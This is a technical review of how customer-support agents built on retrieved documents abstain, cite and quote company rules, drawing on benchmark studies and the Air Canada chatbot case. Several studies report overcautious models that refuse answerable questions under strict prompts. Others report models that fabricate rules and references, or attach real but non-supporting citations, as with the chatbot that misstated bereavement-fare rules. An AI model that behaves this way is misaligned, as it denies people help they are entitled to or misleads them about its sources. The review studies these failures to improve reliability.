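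Models that missed fewer refusals in RefusalBench tended to refuse more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78, but this tradeoff can vary considerably between models. In the Minecraft test, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off had the highest rate of correct abstention, 87.7 percent, but attempted only 78.7 percent of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly almost as often, 83.3 percent of the time, and attempted 95.7 percent of the answerable questions. Switching on reasoning lowered Gemma's correct abstention to 65.0 percent, while it raised that of a small Qwen3 model from 35.0 to 63.4 percent.

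Thakur and colleagues also tried RefusalBench's prompt, which restricts the model to the supplied text, and it made models decline many answerable Minecraft questions. Training a model to abstain had a similar effect. Correct abstention rose from 35.7 to 89.3 percent with Trust-Align 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way, but it attempted only 43.6 percent of answerable questions.

A strict instruction also stops the model from using general knowledge where it would help. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026), strict grounding on medical and general questions produced worse results than no retrieval at all in 30 percent of cases. This matters little for questions about a shop's own returns rules, which the model could only have guessed. It may matter more if the same agent also explains how to clean a coffee machine or clear a browser's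 cache. A firm could apply the instruction only to questions about company rules and let the agent use general knowledge for the rest, as long as the agent can tell the two apart.

### Instructions and worked examples

Developers often add worked examples to a prompt, hoping the model will imitate them more reliably than it follows an instruction. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) compared examples with instructions in models that plan a robot's actions. Each task paired a photograph with a command the robot should not carry out, such as fetching a rubber duck that isn't there. The table shows how often each model abstained on 1,000 such tasks.

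| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Instruction to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Instruction and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

Examples alone did no better than the instruction with the Gemini model and clearly worse with GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding them to the instruction raised the score by 2.8 points with Gemini and 0.3 points with GPT-5.4 Mini. This is the clearest evidence from 2026 models that a plain instruction can have a very large effect, though judging commands from a robot's photograph is quite different from answering questions about a returns policy. Every task called for abstention, so a model that refused all commands would have scored 100 percent. The experiment therefore doesn't show how either method affects responses to commands that the robot should obey.

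The instruction may lead the agent to refuse questions that the documents do answer. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), researchers raised or lowered a model's overall tendency to refuse by changing only how strongly the prompt encouraged refusal and what share of its worked examples ended in "unanswered". A prompt whose examples all end in a refusal may therefore teach the agent to refuse in general. Pairing each example with a similar question that the documents do answer would at least show the model how the two differ.

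A company can also train the model to reply "I don't know" when the retrieved text is on the subject but isn't enough to answer the question. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a banking model whose training data included 17,795 such examples from real conversations, 22 percent of the total.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether an agent abstains too much depends on what its mistakes cost. Let b be the benefit of a right answer, c the cost of a wrong one and r the cost of handing the customer over to a person. If p is the chance that the agent's answer is right, answering brings pb − (1 − p)c on average, and handing over brings −r. The agent should answer only if

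pb − (1 − p)c > −r

Collecting the terms in p gives p(b + c) > c − r, and therefore

p > (c − r) / (b + c)

Suppose a right answer about a refund scores 5, a wrong one −60 and a handover −4. The agent should then answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold of 56/65, or 0.86, so at 80 percent it should hand the question over. A wrong answer about opening hours might score only −10, which lowers the threshold to 0.4, and the agent should usually answer. The threshold also drops when people are hard to reach. If a handover at night scores −20, the refund threshold is 0.62. The scoring rule of Do Rosario and colleagues is a special case that gives 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so its threshold is 0.8.

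The same values can show whether an instruction is worth having. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 questions and its documents leave 100 of them unanswered. Without the instruction, the agent invents answers to 30 of those 100, the rate at which GPT-4o-mini answered Hintsanen's degraded-retrieval questions. With the instruction, it invents none. Each prevented answer avoids a loss of 60 but requires a handover, which uses up 4, so the shop gains 30 × 56 = 1,680. Now suppose the instruction also makes the agent decline 10 percent of the 900 questions it would have answered correctly. For each of those 90, the shop loses a benefit of 5 and uses up 4 on a handover, so it loses 810 in total. The instruction is still worth having, and would be until the agent declined about 21 percent of the 900.

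For a shop with thorough documents, however, the instruction costs more than it saves. If the documents leave only 20 questions in 1,000 unanswered, the instruction prevents six invented answers and saves 336, but declining 10 percent of the other 980 questions costs 882. Such a shop would need milder wording, a better model or a cheaper handover. A company can estimate these figures from its own transcripts, but only if it samples the questions the agent declined as well as the answers it gave.

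Telling a model how heavily wrong answers are penalized does not reliably make it abstain when it is unsure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics problems and difficult exam questions. The prompt offered each model one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is 99 percent sure, but the models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered almost everything. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

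This seems to contradict the large effects that Hintsanen and Yeke and colleagues found. A likely reason is that their instructions named a condition the model could check in its input, such as whether the text contains the answer or the photograph contains the duck. Wang and colleagues' models had to estimate their own chance of being right and use that number to decide whether to answer. If so, "Abstain if no passage states the rule" is a better instruction for a support agent than "Abstain unless you are 86 percent sure".

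The threshold can still be useful if software outside the model applies it. Wang and colleagues discarded answers when the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, with penalties of 10 points or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Every other model tested also improved, but all the averages stayed below zero, the score for never answering. The models were overconfident, and a threshold of 0.86 works as intended only if answers with a stated confidence of 86 percent are right about 86 percent of the time.

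Joren and colleagues had earlier added a second signal to the model's confidence. A separate model judged whether the passages were sufficient, meaning that a plausible answer could be derived from them. Their software used both signals to predict which answers were likely to be wrong and withheld the riskiest. Among the answers that 2024 models still gave, this raised the share that were correct by 2 to 10 percent. The models correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of the questions with insufficient passages, partly from general knowledge, so the researchers did not block all of those questions.

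A support desk has less reason to make that allowance for questions about company rules, because a model can only guess what the rules are. The desk's software can send these questions to a person no matter how confident the model is.

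## Does having to cite a source stop a model from inventing rules?

An answer written under a grounding-only prompt looks the same whether the agent took it from the documents or guessed it. A company can require citations to make the difference visible. It may also hope that having to name a source for every rule will keep the model from inventing rules.

In the example shop, the requirement would work if the agent looked for a rule on price matching, found nothing to cite and told the customer so. It would fail if the agent wrote that the shop matches prices for 14 days and cited rule 4.1, which exists but is about returns.

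### Three ways to produce a citation

A model can cite sources as it writes, or select its evidence first and then write from that. A separate step can also attach sources to a finished answer. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) point out in *Citation Failure in LLMs* that citing while writing is simpler and faster than having a model select evidence first or attach sources later, since both of those take several model calls. An ordinary search program can also attach sources with little computation.

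Most citation requirements in prompts ask the model to cite while it writes. It produces a claim and then a marker, so the probability of the pair is:

P(claim, marker | input) = P(claim | input) × P(marker | claim, input)

An instruction to cite sources can make an unsupported claim less likely from the start, because it is in the input before the model writes anything. But the model chooses each citation marker after writing the claim. If the shop's agent has written "14 days", it has to add a marker next, and the most likely one may be for whichever rule looks closest. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could look for evidence while reasoning, which would be closer to selecting the evidence first.

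Selecting evidence first reverses the order:

P(evidence, claim | input) = P(evidence | input) × P(claim | evidence, input)

*LAQuer* (2025) describes a version in which the model highlights the relevant parts of the documents and then must write from those parts alone. Anthropic's advice to extract quotes before answering is a simpler form of the same idea. When a customer asks the shop about price matching, the agent should find nothing to highlight, which is a strong cue to say that there is no rule. It could still wrongly highlight "within 30 days of delivery" and offer a 30-day price match.

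When a system attaches sources after writing the answer, a search program or another model call looks for a passage for each claim. This order is less common in research, accounting for 18 percent of the approaches that draw on outside documents, according to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025).

If the later step has to attach a source, it will probably attach rule 4.1 to the invented 14-day sentence. If it is allowed to delete claims that have no good match, as in Anthropic's draft-and-check technique, it can remove the sentence before the customer sees it.

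### How the methods compare

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources while writing with adding them afterwards, using four datasets. The study tested four kinds of set-up for each approach, from plain prompting to multi-step systems with retrieval. Nearly all the set-ups used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Two expert annotators judged 100 answers for each combination of set-up and dataset.

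The evidence supported every claim in 78 percent of answers when sources were attached after writing, compared with 69 percent when the model cited while writing. The annotators also recorded citations that were fabricated or pointed outside the set of correct sources, at rates of 37 percent for attaching afterwards and 41 percent for citing while writing.

The error rates of around 40 percent, which would be too high for a support desk, are averages that include set-ups without retrieval, where the model had little to cite from. Adding retrieval helped much more than changing the method. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, it raised the correctness of citations the model made while writing from 27 to 77 percent.

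The ranking also varied by dataset. On ALCE, whose questions often need several sources, the most elaborate system that added citations after writing included 75 percent of the right citations, compared with 37 percent for its counterpart that cited while writing. On FEVER, citing while writing reached 94 percent citation correctness but included only 27 percent of the right citations, while adding them afterwards scored about 75 percent on both measures. A company that blocks every uncited sentence might prefer fewer, more reliable citations if it can accept losing many good answers.

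Saxena and colleagues recommend attaching sources after the text is written for high-stakes uses, but their evidence is modest. On FEVER, this method only had to find a source for a fixed statement, while citing during writing also required producing the statement. They also did not test selecting evidence first, the method that most directly makes the claim depend on the source.

Newer models cite much better while writing, at least when one passage contains the whole answer. Buchmann and Gurevych gave 18 models questions, each with about 20 documents, and measured what share of the necessary documents they cited. They counted only questions the model answered correctly, so that wrong answers wouldn't lower the citation score. GPT-5.2 cited 100 percent of the necessary documents on both datasets where a single document was enough. On two datasets where it usually had to combine documents,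 it cited 87.0 and 93.8 percent.

Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Saxena and colleagues used, also scored above 99 percent with single documents, but only 54.3 and 61.6 percent on the other two datasets. Its poor results in their evaluation are therefore probably due more to the difficulty of the tasks than to an inability to match a sentence to a passage.

When models had to combine documents, they usually cited too few. They tended to cite the document that contained the words of the answer and leave out the others needed to reach it. Suppose a customer of the example shop wants her money back for an unopened kettle. The order record shows that she bought it in a sale, and rule 4.2 allows only an exchange in that case. The answer "You can only exchange it" depends on both documents, but an agent following this pattern would cite only rule 4.2. An employee who checked the citation would find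 a genuine rule but not know whether it applied to her kettle.

All of these questions had an answer in the documents, so the results show that a current model can usually point to the right passage when there is one, but not what it does when the documents contain no answer.

### Does the demand change the answer?

In *Optimizing LLM Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Pipelines in the Financial Domain* (2024), Zhao, Bhathena and colleagues at the bank JPMorgan tested citation and quotation requirements on material very similar to what a support agent uses. They used 800 questions about internal guides to policies and procedures for the bank's customer service staff, and another 800 about its public webpages. They combined nine prompts with six models and 15 retrieval conditions, which varied the number and order of the passages and whether the right one was guaranteed to be included.

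Six of the nine prompts required the model to identify its source, and one of those six also required direct quotes. Neither requirement noticeably affected the quality of the answers. Across all nine prompts, GPT-4's score on the policy guides varied by less than 4 percent and GPT-3.5-turbo's by about 6 percent. The scores of two Llama 2 models varied by around 15 percent, but Zhao and colleagues could not attribute that variation to citing or quoting.

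The OpenAI models put their citations in the required format more than 94 percent of the time, and over 90 percent of their sentences were direct quotes when the prompt asked for them. But their answers scored about the same as before.

Even GPT-4 sometimes answered when the search had missed the necessary passage. Some of these answers repeated related material that did not address the question, and others were made up. Zhao and colleagues call this "pseudo-helpfulness".

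The study is weaker evidence on invention than it first appears, because it scored answers by the words they shared with a reference answer. The score, called token F1, combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "within 30 days of delivery". The invented rule "within 14 days of delivery" has four of the five words right, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. The correct answer "You can return unopened items within 30 days of delivery" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.5, because half of its ten words are not in the reference. Its F1 is 0.67, lower than the invented rule's.

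Requiring citations could therefore have prevented or caused some invented rules with little effect on the score. A large effect would probably still have been visible, since the researchers accepted "No answer found" as correct when the passage was missing. They also tested early models, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4. A better test would ask a current model questions that the documents do not answer, with and without the citation requirement, and count the invented rules.

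### References that do not exist

Requiring citations has a clearer effect when the model has no documents to cite. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references in four fields and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. The share with no match ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The true fabrication rates are probably somewhat lower, because a web search for 75 of the unmatched references found eight real ones.

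Naser also gave the models the same topics without asking for references. None of the 3,030 responses contained a reference, and Naser concludes that the prompt causes the fabrication. This is true of fabricated references, but a model that cites nothing can still make false claims, so removing the request may only change the form of the error.

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) examined 36 academic-style documents from four systems, including ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those from unconstrained prompts more often contained unsupported claims. The result is tentative because the sample is small, but it suggests that a drop in one kind of error doesn't necessarily mean a drop in the others.

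Models can give a reference the required form even when they cannot produce a real one. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for short academic paragraphs with references. In the best case, their software could verify 47.5 percent of a model's references. When the prompt also required sources from a certain range of years, the share fell from 38.1 to 11.9 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5 to 1.9 percent for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, although almost all the references were dated within that range. Some of the unverified references may have been real, but in a sample of 35 that the software could not classify, a manual check found 16 fabricated and only four that clearly existed.

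A support agent with retrieval has an advantage because it can choose its citations from a fixed list of passages. The shop's agent can cite rule 4.1 or rule 4.2. If it cites rule 4.7, simple software can detect that the number is not on the list and reject the answer, which eliminates references to rules that do not exist.

Checking a citation against the list doesn't show whether the rule supports the claim. "We match prices for 14 days (rule 4.1)" passes because rule 4.1 is on the list, even if that rule doesn't cover price matching. Requiring a source for every sentence also puts pressure on a model that has none, and the easiest way to comply is now to cite the nearest real rule. The citation may make an invented rule more convincing than it would be without one. The prompt should at least give the model another way to comply, such as a set reply for questions that no passage answers.

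The protection also disappears if the agent writes web addresses itself. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links from ten models and research agents, most of which could search the web. Between 3 and 13 percent of the links did not work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old webpages, so the pages probably never existed. For four of the OpenAI models, every broken link lacked an archive record.

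Software can correct this error too. When Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for testing links, GPT-5.1's share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6.1 to 0.1 percent. A support desk can avoid the problem by having the agent give only a passage number and letting software insert the web address. Both remedies address only whether the link leads to a real page.

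### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation to a real passage can still mislead about where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish citation correctness, whether the passage supports the claim, from citation faithfulness, whether the model used the passage to produce the claim. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

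- The passage is among those the system retrieved.
- The passage supports the claim.
- The passage had a causal effect on the claim.

By this definition, a citation can be correct without being faithful, though every faithful citation is correct. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that names Berlin. It may take the answer from the document, or it may produce the answer from its training and then cite the document because the two match. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases. If the model cites a document that is only about Berlin's nightlife, the citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful.

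Some critics argue that sources attached after an answer is written are unfaithful by design, because they play no part in writing it. This is a reasonable objection if the citation is supposed to explain the model's behaviour. It matters less to a company that wants to stop invented rules, since a later step that deletes unsupported claims can protect customers without showing how the model produced them.

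Suppose a shop's rule 4.1 gives customers 30 days to return an unopened item, and an agent cites that rule when it tells a customer she has 30 days. The answer is right whether the agent used the rule or repeated the usual period for online shops. If the shop then changes the period in rule 4.1 to 45 days, an agent that was using the rule will now say 45 days. One that was repeating the usual period may still say 30 and cite rule 4.1, which makes its citation incorrect as well as unfaithful.

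Wallat and colleagues propose a similar test, which changes the relevant information in a cited passage. A model that relied on the passage should then change its answer or base it on something else. A company can run this test by editing a few rules before it launches an agent. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, recent models nearly always followed a clear document that contradicted their general knowledge, so models may rarely cite a rule without relying on it when the rule is short and plain.

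Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite irrelevant text. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from 2024 that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. They took a short phrase from the model's answer, added it to another document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when they had picked it at random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

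### How easily a citation moves

The 2024 experiment did not measure how often the model would have cited those documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with a control for this, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They told the model to use only the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer.

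The main test had three steps:

1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence.
2. The researchers copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether the matching sentence now cited the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still available.

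The effect of planting the words is the difference between two rates:

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main test, the second rate is zero by design because the input without the four words is identical to the original, and the researchers had chosen a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence. The table shows how often the citation moved on each dataset.

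| Dataset | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The researchers selected these passages because the model had cited them, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100 percent. With the planted words, the rate was 79 to 90 percent, counting any citation of the altered passage. These high rates therefore do not by themselves show widespread post-rationalization. Part of the 55 percent in the 2024 experiment may have the same explanation.

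Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia, but their experiment supports a narrower claim about how often planting four words in a passage can move a citation to it. It does not measure how often the model cites the wrong passage when the text is unaltered, and the original citation may have been faithful. They also acknowledge that, because the altered passage does contain the planted words, a model told to answer from the passages could cite it simply by following instructions. That explanation is hard to accept in the Joker case, where the planted fragment does not say whom Ledger plays, but they did not check by hand how often it applies.

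Two features of the test may also have raised the rates. The model could cite only one passage per sentence, so it could not cite the altered passage alongside the original. The planted words were also always at the end of a passage, which may have made them more prominent.

Company policies can contain something similar by accident. The words "within 30 days of delivery" might appear in separate rules on returns, missing parcels and faulty goods. An agent could then give the correct returns period but cite the rule on missing parcels. A customer who checked the citation would find the same words and might not notice that they apply to missing parcels. It is hard to estimate from these results how often this would happen, because the rate on RAGTruth was much lower and the researchers could not determine why.

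Training a model to answer correctly does not seem to make its citations more resistant. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None was measurably better than the original, and one was worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9 percent. The test was likely to detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it does not rule out a small improvement.

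The original model replied "I don't know" to between 17 and 37 percent of the questions, depending on the dataset. All the runs used the same prompt, so the results cannot show whether the citation requirement contributed to these replies. On RAGTruth, 123 of the model's 414 answers broke the rule of one citation per sentence, and the researchers discarded them. At that rate, support-desk software that enforced the rule would have to reject or repair about 30 percent of this model's answers.

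### How a model decides to cite

A few words can move a citation, possibly because the model decides whether to cite partly by matching names. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that control this decision. They asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. In the prompt, they told the model to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from general knowledge without a citation.

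They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence. An early layer detected the name "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried that information to the same name in the question. Later layers combined it with other signals, and the result determined whether the model cited. The activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences.

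Changing the model components that control citation had little effect on the answers. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened some of them by 20 percent, the model added a citation in more than 90 percent of the cases where it had wrongly left one out, and its answers stayed almost as accurate. Weakening others removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations. This suggests that partly separate processes can determine what the model answers and whether it cites a source.

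If so, a citation may be most misleading when a passage is on the right subject but lacks the answer. A question about refunding a price difference and a rule about refunding returned goods both contain the word "refund", and that match could lead the agent to cite the rule even if it invented its answer. This goes beyond what van Dort and Heuss tested. They studied one small model with one document at a time and did not trace how it produced the answer, so they could not establish how far the two processes overlap.

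### Real sources that do not support the answer

Commercial legal research tools can cite real sources and still mislead their users. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to three tools that used retrieval: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, less often than GPT-4 on its own.

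In one answer, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph that does not exist in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. According to the answer, the paragraph made certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning a court has no power to hear a late case. That claim was probably wrong in law as well. A support agent could make the same mistake by citing a company's real returns policy for a clause that is not in it. Citing individual clauses by number makes this mistake easier to catch than citing a whole document.

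The study's preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), quotes LexisNexis's promise that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". If this means only that every link leads to a real case, the promise could be true even if the tool's answers misdescribe those cases. A company that advertises a support agent with "verified sources" may be making an equally limited promise.

These figures are no longer a guide to how the same products perform. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it appears to have tested older versions. The broader definition of hallucination is still useful for testing an agent, because a company that counts only citations to missing documents will overlook every invented rule that the agent attributes to a real document.

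### A link to the page that contradicted the answer

In the Air Canada case, the chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which said that the policy did not apply to requests made after travel.

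Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced rate within the period it had given. When Air Canada refused, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page.

The link did not protect Air Canada from liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one page against another. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest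 and fees, for a total of $812.02.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's technology, so the case is not evidence of how often language models cite pages that contradict their answers. But the tribunal treated the chatbot's words like any other part of the company's website, so a company that deploys a language model could face the same argument. Even if every answer links to the correct policy, the company still needs to make sure the answer agrees with it.

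## What does quoting the policy word for word add?

Software can check a quotation by searching the source for the quoted words, which it can't do with a bare citation. For instance, the example shop's agent might invent a 14-day price match and have to quote the rule that grants it. Neither of the shop's rules contains such words, so a text search will catch any that the agent makes up.

But the agent can also pass the search by accurately quoting a real rule that doesn't support its claim. It might tell a customer that she has 30 days to claim a price match and quote rule 4.1, "An unopened item may be returned within 30 days of delivery", which has nothing to do with price matching.

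### Does quoting first improve the answer?

Anthropic recommends having the model extract quotations before answering (quote-first prompting) and having it delete claims from its draft that have no supporting quotation. Either technique can reveal that the policy has no price-matching rule.

Few experiments have measured how much quoting the policy word for word helps, and the closest ones did not count invented policies. In the JPMorgan study, models followed an instruction to quote, but their answers scored about the same. *EviNote-RAG* (2025) similarly reports that prompting models to summarize or select evidence did not affect performance, although training a model to write notes on the supporting evidence improved it.

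Two other studies are more favourable. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to list the line numbers of their evidence before answering. They conclude that citing helps a model reason, but models often list only part of the evidence when a question needs two facts. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 repeat each question with tags around the key facts, then tag the same facts in the answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points on question answering and reading comprehension. Part of that gain probably came from repeating the question, which helped even without tags.

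These tests mostly measured whether models answered correctly. They are weak evidence on whether an agent will report that it found nothing to quote, and getting that report is the main reason for a support desk to use the technique.

A purely extractive system can't misquote, but it still has to choose the right text. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built one for research papers and found that choosing the right text was hard. They compared the words each extractor selected with those human annotators had marked in 100 query-passage pairs. The best extractor, a small model trained for the task, had an F1 score of 53.6 percent, and the best general language model scored 48.7 percent. Short, numbered company rules are probably easier to choose from than research papers.

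### Accurate quotations with incomplete support

Current models are good at copying text. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 medical questions with relevant sections of clinical guidelines, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked the quotations against the guidelines, and a language model then judged whether they supported the claims. The table gives the results for five of the models as a share of the claims each made.

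| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support exists in what the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the shortfall came from claims that contained more detail than their quotations. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy and quoted a sentence that recommended the aspirin but did not mention the week. Less often, a model overstated how strong a recommendation was or applied it to too many patients. A support agent likewise adds unsupported detail if it quotes "An unopened item may be returned" and promises free return postage.

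Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, which gave each quotation more to support. Length doesn't explain the whole difference, because even among claims shorter than 25 words, quotations fully supported only 59 percent of Claude Opus 5's claims, compared with 81 percent of GPT-5.4's. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require that the quotations support every point of a claim, most models improved, but a gap remained.

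These results suggest that deleting every claim without a fully supporting quotation would remove many claims that the policy supports. It would have removed 414 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims, and for 316 of those, the judge found the missing support in sections the model had read. Withholding the whole answer whenever one claim fails could remove even more. GPT-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per answer, so if the failures were independent, only about half of its answers would pass. Support replies that state a single rule in a short sentence should pass more often.

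The questions were also easier than those a support desk gets in one respect, since Zhang and colleagues wrote them from the guidelines and every question had an answer there. The results don't show what the models would have quoted if the answer had been missing.

### A procedure for checking quotations

A company can check an answer before the customer sees it. The steps below follow the ones Zhang and colleagues used to score their models, but add a check on the document's version and a rule for failed answers.

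1. Split the answer into separate claims. This keeps a good quotation for one claim from hiding the lack of one for another.
2. Require a document number and a quotation for each claim. This catches rules that the agent states without any source.
3. Search that document for the quotation, ignoring only differences in spacing. This catches invented or altered wording, and real wording that the agent attributes to the wrong document.
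4. Confirm that the document is the current version. This catches accurate quotations from a policy that the company has replaced.
5. Test whether the quotation and the section around it entail the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is. This catches conclusions that go beyond the rule, and it can catch a rule quoted without its exception.
6. If any claim fails, withhold the answer or hand the customer over to a person. This finds no new errors, but it keeps those already found from reaching the customer.

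The first step, picking out the sentences that make claims, takes judgment. Zhang and colleagues used a language model for it, which kept only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792 sentences, partly because Haiku had worked its quotations into its prose. If this filter wrongly discards a sentence that contains a rule, none of the later steps will check that rule. A support desk can avoid this by having the agent return its claims as a list, each with its own quotation.

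Text matching can be very reliable. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, ran a matcher on 1,340 quotations that one of OpenAI's open models had produced from a collection of research documents. The matcher flagged 84 as doubtful, and a manual check found that 79 were wrong. The model had made up 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. Xu and colleagues did not review the quotations that passed, so the number of errors the matcher missed is unknown.

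The check is most useful for smaller models. In *SEER* (2025), models had to copy out the parts of a text that expressed emotion, and 12 to 16 percent of the passages returned by the three worst small models did not appear in the text. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 31 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations failed the check, compared with none of Claude Opus 5's.

The matching rule should not be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues accepted a quotation with words left out if an ellipsis marked the gap and the remaining fragments occurred in the right order. That would let the shop's agent quote rule 4.1 as "An unopened item may be returned … for a refund" and leave out the 30-day limit. For every model except GPT-4.1 mini, at most about 2 percent of quotations relied on this allowance, so a support desk would lose little by rejecting ellipses. If the rules are short and numbered, the agent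 could give only the number and let software insert the whole rule, so that the agent cannot misquote it.

None of the first four steps would stop the 30-day price match, because the claim has a document number and an exact quotation from a current rule. Only the entailment test can detect that the rule is about returns and does not grant a price match.

That test needs the surrounding section because a quotation can seem to support a claim that the next rule excludes. The agent could quote rule 4.1 in full and promise a refund for the unopened kettle bought in a sale, since that rule alone appears to entail one. The checker would need both rule 4.2 and the order record to catch the error.

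### How well software can test for entailment

An entailment checker takes a source text and a claim and scores how likely it is that the text supports the claim. Some checkers are small models trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether one follows from the other. Developers can also ask a general language model whether the text supports the claim and use the probability it gives to "yes" as the score. The company then sets the score below which a claim fails.

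Bouke compared several trained checkers with the likelihood gap, which needs no training. The table shows how often each ranked a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap, no training | 74.5% | 70.0% | 60.3% |
| General entailment model | 72.1% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 83.1% | 78.8% | 64.7% |
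| Language model as judge | 85.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |

The judge was the most accurate on all three collections but needed about 28 times as much computation per sentence as MiniCheck. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck scored 83.1 percent when it read all the passages together and 79.2 percent when it read them one at a time, which is some support for including the surrounding section.

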